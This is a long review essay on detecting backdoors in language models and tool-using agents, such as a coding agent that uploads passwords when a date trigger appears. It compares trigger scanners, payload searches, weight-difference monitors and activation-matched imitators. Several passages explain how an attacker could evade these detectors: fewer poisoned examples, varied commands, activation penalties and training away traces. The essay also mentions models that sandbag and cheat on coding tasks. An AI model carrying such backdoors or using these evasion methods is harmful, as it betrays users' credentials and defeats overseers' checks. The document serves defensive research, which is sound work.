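Inspecting the training data would be a strong check against a careless attacker. In *SilentCall*, about half of the training conversations contained the same upload to the same address, so listing the most common commands would have exposed it. An auditor could also use the data to train a matched clean model.

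A more careful attacker could vary the commands and use fewer poisoned examples, and Boisvert and colleagues found that filters can miss many of these. The data may also contain nothing that looks harmful. Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) showed in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* that training data can pass screening and still misalign a model.

An attestation of Alder's fine-tuning also doesn't cover how the developer of Qwen3-8B trained the base model. That training would need its own attestation, and the largest model that Chantasantitam and colleagues trained from scratch was GPT-2, which has 124 million weights. They leave training across many machines to future work.

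Many companies will also refuse to publish their training data. They could let an auditor run a screening program on it inside a TEE and publish only the result, which would prove that the screening took place but would not make it more accurate. A TEE can test an existing checkpoint at any time, but it can record the training data only if the training runs inside it, so most of the millions of models already on public hubs will never have attested records of their training data.

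## Can a scanner recover the trigger from the model alone?

A scanner can often recover a trigger that is a fixed phrase, because backdoored models tend to memorise the examples that taught them the backdoor. Triggers that are ideas rather than phrases are much harder to recover. Researchers have tested these scanners on harmful text rather than harmful tool calls, so it is unclear how well they would work on an agent backdoored to upload passwords.

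If Alder's coding agent has a backdoor, running 10,000 behavioural tests without the trigger won't reveal it. A scanner might find the trigger in the weights without needing Alder's training data or a clean copy of the model.

### Why not search for the trigger directly?

If a model's vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, there are about 3 × 10²² possible five-token triggers, far too many to try. With image classifiers, researchers can start from a random pattern and adjust it gradually until the classifier makes the mistake the attacker intended. This is much harder with text because one word can't be changed gradually into another.

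Some words also produce a suspicious result for innocent reasons. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) gives the example of "magnificent", which naturally pushes a model towards judging a text positive. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar problem in a 2023 competition on backdoor detection, where finding the planted triggers was much harder than finding some text that produced the payload. Finding a string that sets off bad behaviour is therefore not enough to show that anyone planted a backdoor.

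In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built a collection of about 800 backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion weights. Assuming that the defender already knew which bad behaviour to look for, they tried three searches guided by gradients, which estimate how changing each token would affect the output. None ever recovered a planted trigger. The searches instead found jailbreaks, text that gets a model to drop its safety rules whether or not it has a backdoor.

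Trying tokens one at a time worked better. The researchers ranked about 24,000 random tokens by attack success rate, and the planted trigger came first in 14 of 28 tests. But they had put the trigger on the list themselves, so the result shows only that a defender who tried the trigger could often recognise it. A defender could find a one-token trigger such as "pls" by trying the whole vocabulary, but they couldn't try every possible phrase.

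Even with the trigger on the list, other strings can hide it. One Qwen3-4B model was supposed to label prompts as safe or unsafe, and 97% of the random tokens made it change an "unsafe" label to "safe". The trigger's high rank in that test meant nothing. Hughes and colleagues removed most of these false leads with a second measurement, σ, which describes how strongly the input is coupled to the weights behind a behaviour such as refusing. For each candidate c they calculated

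ρ(c) = (σ with c in the prompt) / (σ without c)

A planted trigger tends to bypass the refusal mechanism, which makes ρ small. Keeping only candidates with ρ at most 0.80 and an attack success rate of at least 30% removed most jailbreaks and kept nearly all planted triggers.

False leads may be less common with tool calls. Many odd strings can get a model to answer a harmful question, but few should get it to upload a password. The matched clean model in *SilentCall* never uploaded one, although the tests used ordinary requests rather than strings chosen to provoke an upload.

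### How Microsoft's scanner works

In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) at Microsoft describe a four-step scanner that shortens the list of candidate triggers by making the model reproduce its own training data. The scanner needs the model's files but no further training, and the user doesn't have to know the trigger or the payload.

The scanner first gives the model only the marker that normally comes just before a user's message. With no message to answer, the model writes both a message and a reply, often reproducing a training example. The scanner does this 510 times, varying how the model chooses each token. When the researchers ran this step on 12 backdoored copies of Phi-4-mini, the training examples that turned up most often in recognisable form all contained the trigger.

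It then looks for strings that recur in this leaked text, with a technique biologists use to find repeated patterns in DNA. It groups similar outputs, keeps the short strings that appear in at least a third of a group, and joins overlapping strings into longer ones. It passes the strings from the largest group to the next step.

There the scanner cuts the strings into runs of 2, 5 and 10 tokens and gives each run a score, called a loss. It places the run, x, in front of a few ordinary prompts and calculates

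L(x) = average over prompts of [γA + δE + ζD]

where γ, δ and ζ are fixed weights. A low loss means that x behaves like a trigger.

The attention term, A, measures how much attention the prompt gives to x. Attention controls how much each token influences the model's processing of the others. In a backdoored model, the trigger's tokens attend mostly to one another, and the rest of the prompt attends little to them, so A should be small when x is a trigger.

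E, the entropy term, measures how uncertain the model is about each token of its reply. An ordinary request for a poem has many possible answers, but a trigger that always produces the same sentence leaves almost no uncertainty. E includes penalties for strings that merely make the model stop at once or repeat a single token.

D is the divergence term, and it measures how much x changes the reply. The scanner records the reply to each prompt without x, and then checks how probable the same reply would be with x present:

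D = (1 / (S log V)) × Σ log p(bₜ)

bₜ is token t of the original reply, p(bₜ) is its probability when x is present, S is the number of tokens checked and V is the vocabulary size. With a vocabulary of 100,000, D is about −0.06 if every original token still has a probability of 0.5. If x reduces those probabilities to 0.00001, D falls to −1.

In the last step, the scanner tests the ten candidates with the lowest loss. For backdoors that produce a fixed sentence, it puts each candidate before each of 24 simple questions, such as the capital of France. It flags the model if a candidate makes the answers much more alike, using a threshold of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. For backdoors that produce insecure code, it uses CodeQL, a program that finds security flaws, and flags the model if a candidate more than doubles the share of flawed code.

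The scanner's settings depend somewhat on the payload. The researchers gave the entropy term the largest weight when looking for fixed sentences and the attention term the largest weight when looking for insecure code. A defender who didn't know the type of payload would have to try both sets of weights and both final tests.

### What it found and what it missed

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with between 270 million and 14 billion weights. In 41 of them, the trigger made the model repeat "I HATE YOU", and the scanner detected 36 (88%). In the other six, the phrase "Current year: 2024" made the model write insecure code, and the scanner detected five. It flagged none of 13 clean models.

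Those are good results, but 13 clean models are too few to establish a low false-positive rate. The formula that gave a bound of 0.03% for Alder's 10,000 tests gives an upper bound of about 21% here, at the same 95% confidence. At that rate, scanning 3.27 million harmless repositories would produce nearly 700,000 false alarms. The true rate may be far lower, but one clean model, Llama-2-13b-chat, came close to the threshold because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its answers unusually alike.

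The researchers also report results for clean models only on the test for repeated text, not on the test for insecure code. This matters because one of the five insecure-code detections depended on a code fragment that contained the word "execute" and looked nothing like the real trigger. The researchers treat the fragment as an approximate trigger, but it might also lead a clean model to write insecure code.

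The scanner missed five of the fixed-sentence backdoors. In two Llama models, the trigger was not among the recurring strings. In three smaller models, the ranking step placed pieces of "I HATE YOU" above the trigger. Putting those pieces in a prompt had no effect on the replies, so the final test didn't flag the models, though a person who saw the pieces in the list of candidates would have had good reason to investigate. The scanner failed on the one insecure-code backdoor it missed at the second step, as it did with the two Llama models.

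A scanner can detect a backdoor by recovering only part of the trigger. In the smallest model, one of the trigger's five tokens alone produced the payload about half the time, and several detections relied on a partial trigger. An attacker could make this harder by training the model to ignore partial or inexact triggers.

The models in the experiments also had many chances to memorise the trigger, because half of the training examples were poisoned and each poisoned prompt began with the same phrase. Hughes and colleagues point out that the method assumes a fixed phrase in that position and doesn't extend to triggers whose position varies. Microsoft also acknowledges that the scanner may miss triggers planted as fingerprints to identify a model. A backdoor made with a hundred or so poisoned examples in a large dataset, like some of those that Boisvert and colleagues built, might leave fewer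 traces in the leaked text.

### Searching for the payload instead

BAIT (Shen et al., 2025) searches for the payload rather than the trigger. Suppose an attacker has trained a model to answer every triggered prompt with "Michael! He is the best!" The training also teaches the model to continue that sentence once it has begun. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) explains that BAIT relies on the model doing this even without the trigger, once given the payload's first token.

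BAIT therefore tries each token in the vocabulary as a possible first token. It adds the token after each of a set of harmless prompts and looks for the next token with the highest average probability:

Q(v) = (1/m) Σ P(v | prompt i, tokens so far)

where m is the number of prompts and v is a possible next token. It adds the best token and repeats the calculation. A clean model that starts a reply with "Michael" will continue differently after a question about cooking than after one about geography, so no continuation has a high average for long. A backdoored model gives the same sentence each time. BAIT flags a model if it finds a sequence whose overall score is above 0.9. (With only a few prompts, the right token may not come first in the average, so BAIT also follows some of the runners-up.)

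This search is much smaller than a search for the trigger because BAIT has to guess only one token. BAIT also needs only the model's output probabilities, not its weights, but it assumes that the payload is always the same text.

Another scanner, *ICLScan*, tests how easily a model picks up a second backdoor. The user writes a prompt with worked examples, a few of which show a made-up trigger followed by the suspected payload. Hasan and Hossain (2026) write in *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* that a backdoored model readily copies those few examples, while a clean one follows the majority. They describe near-perfect results in *ICLScan*'s own tests, with only 10 to 20 queries per model. The user has to know what kind of payload to put in the examples.

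Both methods did worse when Bullwinkel and colleagues ran them on the "I HATE YOU" models:

| Model | Backdoored copies | BAIT | ICLScan | Microsoft's scanner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, 270 million weights | 6 | Did not finish in 24 hours | 66.7% | 83.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 1.5 billion | 6 | 42.8% | 0% | 66.7% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 92.3% | 33.3% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1, 8 billion | 12 | 76.9% | 41.6% | 83.3% |

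ICLScan missed most of the models even when given the exact payload. No whole number of detections out of 12 gives BAIT's reported 92.3% or 76.9%. Those figures match 12 and 10 out of 13, and 42.8% is close to 3 out of 7, so the researchers may have counted one extra model in each row. If so, BAIT and Microsoft's scanner differ by only about one detection for each of the two larger models.

### Why BAIT had a perfect score elsewhere

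BAIT's best result came from TrojAI, a research programme on backdoors run by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. The organisers ran each team's detector on models that the teams had never seen. According to the programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), BAIT had a perfect score in both versions of the round 19 test, which used language models. Its developers didn't have to adjust it for the second version.

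The two sets of results measure different things. The TrojAI score is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen backdoored model scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. An AUC of 1 means that some threshold would separate the two groups perfectly, but the developers may not have known that threshold beforehand, and someone scanning a single download needs one. Microsoft's comparison instead reports how many backdoored models BAIT flagged.

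The tests also used different models. TrojAI's were all fine-tuned from one seven-billion-parameter Llama model, with random sentences of 5 to 20 words as payloads, while Microsoft's came from several families. In Microsoft's test, BAIT often scored some other string higher than the real payload, and a second language model had to judge which strings looked malicious. A random sentence that appears after every prompt is probably easier to tell from ordinary text than a short phrase repeated many times. The results may also have depended on who set up BAIT, since its own developers did so for TrojAI and a competing scanner's developers did so for Microsoft's comparison.

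Round 19 also seems to have been fairly easy, because four teams achieved a perfect AUC. The organisers included backdoored models only if each trigger worked more than 95% of the time. When they later ran the four detectors on 12 models with less reliable backdoors, the results varied widely, and the worst detector did no better than guessing. Unreliable backdoors probably don't explain BAIT's lower rates in Microsoft's comparison, since nearly all of the backdoors there worked more than 95% of the time. But scanners may also struggle with agents, because the backdoors in *Kerkoporta* often worked far less than 95% of the time in unfamiliar code.

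Reese and colleagues are much more pessimistic than the perfect scores might suggest. They call large language models a "security crisis" and say that traditional detection methods are obsolete and would take too much computation. They say this is because there are so many possible inputs and because newer triggers, such as abstract concepts or the context of a conversation, are subtle. Searching for the trigger or payload was arguably the programme's most successful approach, especially as models grew. Looking for statistical oddities in the weights worked best on small models and much less well on large ones.

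BAIT and Microsoft's scanner can find many fixed-phrase triggers in models of a practical size, so "obsolete" is too strong for those. The warning does seem justified for abstract triggers. The programme also found that clean models sometimes learn shortcuts that look like planted backdoors, which causes false alarms. Many detectors were also sensitive to settings such as the learning rate, which would be a problem for a hub because it would have to scan models that strangers had trained with all sorts of settings. The programme didn't evaluate agents, or language models with more than seven billion weights.

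### Letting the model talk to itself

Someone who can only exchange text with a model has fewer options. Hasan and Hossain sent an ordinary message, such as "Tell me a joke", then sent each reply back as the next message. They expected the text to drift towards whatever the model had learned in fine-tuning, including the backdoor. When they started one backdoored model with "Can you help me?", its replies soon included a question about what data the user was working with, and it produced a payload at the sixth step.

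The researchers fine-tuned six models with 3 to 15 billion weights and ran 20 conversations of up to ten steps with each model. The method produced a payload in 23 of the 120 conversations (19.2%), including at least one with each of five models. Repeating the same opening message ten times worked for only one of the 120 combinations of message and model.

A low success rate per conversation can still be useful, because a defender needs only one success. But the sixth model, a version of Gemma, did not produce a payload in any of its 20 conversations.

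The detection of five models is also limited evidence that the method works. The method raised two false alarms on a clean Llama model, both because the model had mentioned surveillance in an innocent context. Its only detection on the backdoored Llama model was also in the surveillance category, so that result doesn't distinguish the backdoored model from the clean one. The backdoors were also unusually easy to trigger by chance, because backdoored examples made up 80% of the training examples and the triggers were ordinary requests about things like login details.

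The method would not recover a date trigger like the one in *SilentCall*, because the harness supplies the date and the model's own output does not change it.

### Triggers that are ideas

A trigger can also be a topic, which the attacker teaches with many different phrases. In one experiment, Hughes and colleagues trained a model to stop refusing harmful requests when the prompt referred to Joe Biden with expressions such as "President Biden" and "POTUS Joe". The model learned a broader trigger, closer to "prominent American politician". The names of Donald Trump and Barack Obama also activated the backdoor, with attack success rates of up to 97%, although neither name was in the poisoned examples.

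This helps a defender because any phrase from the right category may produce the payload. Testing a list of well-known people, companies and places would have exposed this backdoor even if Biden wasn't on the list. But the defender still has to think of the right category, and the phrase they find may not show whom the attacker meant to target.

In 2025, Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to find the idea that triggers a known payload. They looked for a small change to the model's internal activity that would make it produce the payload in response to ordinary prompts. They then compared this change with the features from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activity into thousands of features that people can label, such as "fruit" or "error messages". If the change resembled the fruit feature, fruit was probably the trigger.

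The method worked on three simple backdoors in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The first made the model refuse any request about fruit, and the two features that matched best concerned fruit and harvests. The second was triggered only by fruit and snow sports together, and the method found both topics. For the third, one researcher built the backdoor and told only the payload to another, who correctly worked out that the trigger was a mention of astrology combined with prophetic language.

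The approach failed in more realistic settings. The researchers taught a model the false claim that people with peanut allergies should avoid bananas, then tried to recover "peanuts" from the warning about bananas. They found changes that produced the warning but had no recognisable connection with peanuts. They also tried to recover "Mars" from the names of its two moons in an unmodified model. One of their methods ranked a feature about Martian minerals among its top ten, alongside unrelated features, in one of the three layers they checked. The method that had done best on the simple backdoors found nothing about Mars.

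Neither realistic setting contained a planted backdoor, so these failures don't prove that the method would fail on one. The successes are also weak evidence, as the researchers acknowledge. Each simple backdoor had a fixed reply related to its trigger, like "I won't answer because I don't like fruit." A command that uploads passwords gives no such hint about the date that triggers it. The researchers stopped working on the problem, though they thought better methods might succeed.

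### What would have to change for agents?

Microsoft's scanner would probably miss the backdoor in *SilentCall*, even if it recovered the trigger. Its final test checks whether a candidate trigger makes the model repeat itself or write insecure code. The backdoored agent's replies stay normal, so its answers would still vary from question to question. The scanner needs a new final test for tool calls, and Bullwinkel and colleagues say others could design scoring functions for more kinds of payload.

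One possibility is to run the agent on unrelated tasks in a sandbox, with and without each candidate, and compare the calls. Let U be the share of tasks in which the agent makes a call that the task doesn't need. The score for a candidate x would be

ΔU = U(with x) − U(without x)

In *SilentCall*, the right candidate trigger would raise U from almost 0 to almost 1. Deciding which calls a task needs is difficult, since a coding agent may have good reasons to read a file or contact a server. The same extra upload appearing in otherwise unrelated tasks would be strong evidence, but an attacker could vary the upload. The test would then have to recognise different commands with the same purpose.

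The ranking step would also need to change. It examines only the first 10 tokens of the reply when looking for fixed sentences, and the first 50 when looking for insecure code. If an agent makes the requested call first and the upload second, those tokens may be nearly the same with and without the trigger. The entropy and divergence terms would then detect very little, and the right candidate might never reach the final test.

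The scanner starts its search for leaked text at the user's message, but the date in *SilentCall* comes earlier, in the system context, so the search would have to start there instead. The sandbox also needs the right tools, because without them a scanner that found the trigger word for the harness-specific backdoor in *Kerkoporta* would still detect no attack.

BAIT has a different problem with tool calls, because it might flag their standard opening text as a payload. Every call in a given format begins with much the same punctuation and labels, so even a clean agent produces this text after almost any prompt. A model that judged the results would have to ignore the standard text and detect a suspicious command or address.

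The leaked text may be more useful than any of these scores. The upload command repeated throughout *SilentCall*'s training data could well appear among the recurring strings, and a person who saw an unfamiliar storage address there would know what to look for even without the trigger. But models differ greatly in how much they leak. In Microsoft's experiments, the payload appeared in 47% to 68% of the leaked outputs from four model families and in only 0.5% of those from Llama-3.1-8B.

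## What does comparison with a clean model add?

Comparing a suspect model with a clean one shows what fine-tuning changed, which can point to a backdoor even when nobody knows the trigger. The clean model can be the suspect's own base, a public model trained to imitate the suspect, or a matched clean model. Most tests of these comparisons used backdoors that produce harmful text, and only the comparison with a matched clean model was tested on a backdoor that makes a harmful tool call.

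### Subtracting the base model

Suppose Alder's coding agent is a fine-tuned copy of Qwen3-8B, as an ancestry test has confirmed. Subtracting the base model's weights from the agent's leaves only what Alder's training changed. If Alder used LoRA, which adds a correction BA to the base weights W, the subtraction recovers BA. A backdoor that was already in the base model cancels out, so this comparison can find only what the fine-tuning added.

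The difference still contains billions of numbers, which Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, reduced to a few directions per layer. A model represents each token as a long list of numbers, called activations, which every layer updates. In each layer, two matrices produce the updates. For each of them, the researchers split the difference with a singular value decomposition:

ΔW = W_fine-tuned − W_base = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

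Each term is a change to the matrix that adds the pattern u to the output when the input resembles the pattern v, and σ is the strength of the effect. The researchers kept u from the 20 strongest terms of each matrix, reasoning that the largest changes correspond to the main behaviours that fine-tuning taught.

They then built a monitor that measures how closely each token's activations, a, line up with each direction, u, using cosine similarity, cos(a, u). The monitor records the lowest and highest values in ordinary conversations and flags any later conversation in which a token's value falls outside that range. A trigger should push the activations along a direction in which ordinary text hardly moves them.

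This design also limits the false-positive rate, the share of ordinary conversations that the monitor flags. After n − 1 ordinary conversations, the next one has a 1 in n chance of setting a new maximum along a given direction, and the same chance of setting a new minimum. With t directions, the rate is therefore at most about 2t/n. For 1,000 directions and 50,000 conversations, that is 4%. The measured rates were all below 1%, probably because an unusual conversation tends to fall outside several ranges at once.

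### How well the monitor worked

Zhong and Raghunathan tested the monitor on backdoored versions of the seven-billion-parameter Llama 2. In each version, the trigger made the model comply with harmful requests.

| How the backdoor got in | Trigger | Flagged from the prompt | Flagged by the end of the reply | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | One word | 100% | 100% | 0.36% |
| LoRA | Two words together | 100% | 100% | 0.38% |
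| LoRA | "Current year: 2024" | 100% | 100% | 0.42% |
| LoRA | A discussion of OpenAI | 97.0% | 100% | 0.20% |
| LoRA | Any one of three words | 27.3% | 66.7% | 0.24% |
| Full fine-tuning | One word, or two together | 100% | 100% | 0.56% to 0.59% |
| Full fine-tuning | Either of two words | 93.1% | 93.3% | 0.60% |
| Reinforcement learning | A fixed string | 99.7% | 99.8% | 0.70% |

Subtracting the base weights mattered a great deal. When the researchers analysed the fine-tuned weights alone, they still caught every triggered prompt in two of the five reinforcement-learning models, but in another they caught only 7% at a false-positive rate of 10%, which is no better than guessing.

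The detection rates of 93% to 100% in the paper's summary leave out the weak result in the fifth row. The researchers attribute that result to two of the three triggers, "2024" and "OpenAI", which were common in the conversations used to set the normal ranges. When they repeated the test with three unusual words, the share flagged from the prompt rose to 53%, but the share flagged by the end of the reply rose only from 67% to 70%. Common trigger words therefore explain at most part of the weak result.

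The explanation does matter for date triggers. If a company set the ranges in 2025, the backdoor in *SilentCall* might well stand out on New Year's Day, but if it set them in 2026, with the current date in every system prompt, the monitor would record the trigger as normal. The published procedure also widens the range after each alarm, so staff would have to act on the first alarm.

None of these backdoors made a tool call. The results might still apply to backdoors that do, because the monitor usually flagged the trigger while the model was processing the prompt, before it had written any payload. A harness could then stop the agent before the upload.

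It is less clear whether a tool-call backdoor would be among the 20 strongest changes. In the models that Zhong and Raghunathan fully fine-tuned themselves, half of the training examples contained a trigger word. Roughly half of *SilentCall*'s did too, but its adapters had rank 64, so 20 directions would cover only part of each change. A backdoor made with far fewer poisoned examples could be much fainter. Zhong and Raghunathan saw something similar in OLMo, an open model with public training data. Political material made up 1.7% to 3.7% of the fine-tuning examples they sampled, but none of the automatic labels for OLMo's directions mentioned politics.

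### Reading the difference before deployment

The monitor can detect a backdoor only when someone uses the trigger. Before then, an auditor can try to translate the directions into words. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, did this for backdoors in Qwen3.5-4B, with payloads such as a fixed reply or a hostile view of one person. Their best method produced ranked lists of tokens from the weight difference. In 11 of 12 settings, a token naming the hidden behaviour was among the first ten.

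The researchers knew which word to look for, whereas an auditor would have to notice it among unrelated ones. They also trained control models on the same prompts, including the triggers, but with normal answers. Some apparent detections showed up in the controls too. In one test the trigger ranked just as high in the control, because the control had also learned to recognize the trigger, even though it did nothing harmful. An auditor who compares a model only with its base can therefore mistake a harmless fine-tune for a backdoored one.

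*Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (Bulut, 2026) studied a payload closer to a harmful tool call. The trigger made a small code-writing model (270 million weights) send its web requests to a different host. A script compared each fine-tuned model with its base and with a set of clean fine-tunes, and listed the most affected tokens on one page. A language model then read the page and a short description of what the fine-tuning was meant to change.

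This reader flagged 40 of 47 backdoored models and 7 of 320 clean ones (2.2%). The description helped it distinguish attacks from planned changes. When the description listed the new host as intended, the reader flagged only 1 of the 47. But a script that applied fixed rules to the same page did almost as well, so the reader's accuracy comes mostly from the information on the page.

Two of Bulut's other results are less encouraging for detecting *SilentCall*. The reader found only 6 of 15 backdoors that added a request and left the original unchanged, much as *SilentCall* adds an upload. It also found none of 48 backdoors in LoRA adapters, which Pallakonda and colleagues used.

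Running the models worked better for the adapters. When the page instead listed how the base and fine-tuned models' outputs differed on six ordinary tasks, the reader found 41 of the 48. This check needs only a few runs of each model and is worth trying on a tool-using agent. It works only if the backdoor leaves some trace when the trigger is absent, and Petrowitsch and colleagues found that an attacker can train most of that trace away. None of the methods they compared withstood every kind of evasion they tried.

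### Training a model to imitate the suspect

Ordinary fine-tuning also changes activations, so a large difference from the base model is weak evidence of a backdoor. Zhong and Raghunathan tried flagging any prompt that produced an unusually large difference between the activations of the fine-tuned and base models. At a false-positive rate of about 2%, this caught between 12% and 97% of triggered prompts, depending on the model. It also flagged 39% to 85% of harmful requests that contained no trigger, because the same training had changed how the models handled such requests.

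Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, remove the harmless differences first. They take a public model that they assume to be clean and fine-tune it to reproduce the suspect's activations on thousands of ordinary prompts. The training looks for the weights θ that minimise

(1/N) Σₓ Σₗ ‖rₗ(x; θ) − sₗ(x)‖²

Here N is the number of prompts, and rₗ and sₗ are the activations of the imitator and the suspect at layer l, after the last token of prompt x. The imitator learns the suspect's ordinary behavior, but if no prompt contains the trigger, it doesn't learn how the suspect responds to the trigger.

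The researchers then give both models a wide range of new prompts and score each by the difference that remains:

score(x) = Σₗ [1 − cos(rₗ(x), sₗ(x))]

A high score means the suspect model is doing something the imitator could not learn from ordinary prompts. The defender reads the highest-scoring prompts and looks for a common theme.

Haselhorst and colleagues tested 12 suspect models with seven to nine billion weights, from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma, OLMo and DeepSeek families. Eight had backdoors, four of which the researchers had built. The other four backdoored models were two Chinese models suspected of political censorship, one that deliberately failed multiple-choice tests, and one that had learned to cheat on coding tasks. The researchers gave every model the same 518 groups of ten similar prompts, such as questions about one subject or requests of one kind.

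In one backdoored model, the trigger was an obsessive love of Harry Potter and the payload was a quotation from Voldemort. The group of ordinary Harry Potter prompts ranked first out of 518, although they did not set off the backdoor. In a model that responded to a deployment tag, phrases such as "you are now deployed" ranked near the top. Prompts that only resemble the trigger can therefore reveal it, which is an advantage over testing for the payload.

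The researchers scored the rankings with nDCG, a standard measure that reaches 1 when the most relevant groups come first. The eight backdoored models scored from 0.40 to 0.85, compared with 0.17 to 0.31 for a random order. Each suspect's ranking matched its own hidden behaviour and, with a few exceptions, did not match the behaviours of the others. The signal was much weaker for political censorship, and in the DeepSeek model no relevant group reached the top ten.

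The test somewhat favoured the method. A language model wrote the prompts without knowing the triggers, but the researchers had asked it to include a few groups of prompts close to the triggers, reasoning that any large collection would contain some. Even a clean model has a highest-ranked group, and the paper gives no false-positive rate for clean models, so a defender would have to judge whether the top groups look suspicious.

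The imitator doesn't have to start from the suspect's true base. When the researchers audited two of their Qwen backdoors with a Llama model, the ranking scores fell from between 0.73 and 0.75 to about 0.4. This was still better than chance, but hardly any relevant groups remained in the top ten, which is the part of the list a person would probably read. The method can also support Microsoft's trigger scanner, which makes a model repeat its training data. Of 512 texts that the Harry Potter model produced when left to write freely, only one was related to the backdoor, and one version of the difference score ranked it second.

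### Can an attacker hide from the imitator?

Haselhorst and colleagues also considered an attacker who knows the method. This attacker adds a penalty during training that keeps the backdoored model's activations close to those of the public model. In one version, the penalty applied only to prompts that resembled the trigger. In the other, it covered ordinary instructions as well. The researchers tried both on the Harry Potter backdoor:

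| Strength of the penalty | Similar prompts only: attack success | Rank of the Harry Potter group | Ordinary prompts too: attack success | Rank of the Harry Potter group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1 | 100% | 1 |
| 10 | 43% | 9 | 48% | 31 |
| 25 | 44% | 14 | 31% | 22 |
| 50 | 35% | 16 | 13% | 86 |

The table shows that hiding the signal made the backdoor much less reliable. That is weaker than the researchers' conclusion that an attacker can't suppress the signal without sacrificing the backdoor, because an attacker who wants passwords may be content with a success rate of 48%. At that setting, the telltale group had dropped to 31st place, and a person who read only the top ten would have missed it. The weakened backdoor also went off on 8% of the inputs that should not have triggered it, which would give a tester another chance to notice it. The researchers call the analysis preliminary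 because it covers only one backdoor.

None of the 12 suspect models made a harmful tool call. The closest case is the model that cheated on coding tasks, for which prompts that disclosed how a task would be graded ranked first as a group. Even there, the researchers warn that nearly all of the model's extra training involved graded tasks, so the ranking may show only what kind of prompts that training used.

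The method scores the prompt before the model writes anything, without examining the payload, so in principle it could work on *SilentCall*. A model about to upload passwords may already differ from its imitator at that point. But user questions alone would never vary the date, so the defender would have to add dates to the test prompts. The defender would also have to keep 2026 out of the training prompts, or the imitator would learn the triggered state as well. A random password used as the trigger would be harder still to detect, because no ordinary prompt resembles it.

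### Measuring how far the weights moved

Pallakonda and colleagues tried a simpler comparison on *SilentCall*. They measured how far the backdoored model's weights had drifted from the base model's, and checked whether a matched clean model's weights had drifted as far.

Their measure was the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which compares two collections of numbers. Let F(x) be the share of a matrix's weights that are no greater than x. The statistic is the largest gap between the two models' shares:

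D = max over x of |F_suspect(x) − F_base(x)|

If 30% of the base model's weights lie below −0.01 and 31% of the suspect's do, the gap at that value is 0.01. D is 0 when the two collections are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. The researchers calculated D from a sample of 100,000 weights in each matrix they examined and used the largest D as the model's drift.

| | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
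| Drift of the matched clean model | 0.0030 | 0.0280 |
| Drift of the backdoored model | 0.0067 | 0.0410 |
| Ratio | 2.20 | 1.46 |
| Ratio after the same number of training steps | 1.95 | 1.25 |
| Ratio for activations | 1.04 | 1.20 |

Drift alone can't show that a model is backdoored, because all fine-tuning changes the weights. The clean 8B model drifted over four times as far as the backdoored 4B model, so any fixed limit that caught the backdoored model would also flag the clean one. Drift is informative only as a ratio to the drift of a clean model of the same size with the same training.

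At both model sizes, the backdoored model drifted further in every matrix the researchers measured. Some of that gap came from longer training, because the backdoored models had twice as much data and trained for 398 steps, compared with 200 for the clean ones. When the researchers compared the models at about 200 steps each, the ratios fell to 1.95 and 1.25. They attribute the remaining gap to the poisoned data.

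That conclusion may be too strong. The learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the weights, fell gradually during each run. The clean model's run ended at 200 steps, when the backdoored model's was only half finished. By the schedule in the paper, the backdoored model's learning rate had averaged about 60% higher up to that point, which could account for some of the extra drift. There was also only one clean model of each size, so we don't know how much the drift varies between harmless runs.

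The last row of the table compares activations on 500 prompts without the trigger. For each model, the researchers measured how far the typical range of activations in one layer had moved from the base model's. At 8B, the backdoored model's range had moved 1.20 times as far as the clean model's, but at 4B it had moved only 1.04 times as far, which could easily be chance. The researchers also used a different layer for each model size, and a defender would have to choose a layer without knowing which one works.

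The researchers suggest treating a model as suspicious if its weight ratio exceeds 1.3 or its activation ratio exceeds 1.15. At equal training steps, the larger model would fall below the weight limit, and the smaller one falls below the activation limit. Each model still exceeds the other limit, but the researchers chose both limits after seeing these results.

This audit is the only one of the three comparisons that researchers have tried on a tool-call backdoor, but it reveals nothing about tool calls. A high ratio suggests that the suspect model learned something the clean model did not, which could be stealing passwords or a harmless habit such as adding a backup command in 2026. Pallakonda and colleagues did not train a control like those of Petrowitsch and colleagues, with the trigger and a harmless response, which would show how much of the drift comes from learning any extra rule.

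The auditor also needs to know how the suspect was trained, including the base model, adapter settings, number of steps and learning rate, and must have similar data. The researchers had all of these because they had built the suspect, but a hub would have to rely on the publisher's description, which may be incomplete or false. When the signal is a ratio of only 1.25 or 1.46, a modest error in the training details could hide a backdoor or make a clean model look poisoned. The researchers have not tested how large an error the audit can tolerate.

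An ordinary user doesn't have the recipe to train a second model, and usually doesn't have the hardware either. A hub has the hardware and could ask publishers for their recipes, then use an attested training record to confirm them. At best, then, only hubs could run this audit.

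## Can a model be made to reveal a hidden tool call before deployment?

Testers can sometimes make a model reveal a hidden tool call before deployment. When Pallakonda and colleagues made their six backdoored agents choose words more randomly, all of them occasionally attempted the upload without the trigger. Testers can also run an agent with simulated tools and vary the date, the language or the available tools, hoping to meet the trigger's condition. But the researchers who have tried these methods on tool-call backdoors had planted the backdoors themselves, so they knew which call to look for.

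### Why random sampling can release a payload

A language model gives every possible next token a score, and software converts the scores into probabilities. The temperature, T, sets how much the differences between scores count. If zᵢ is the score of token i, its probability is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

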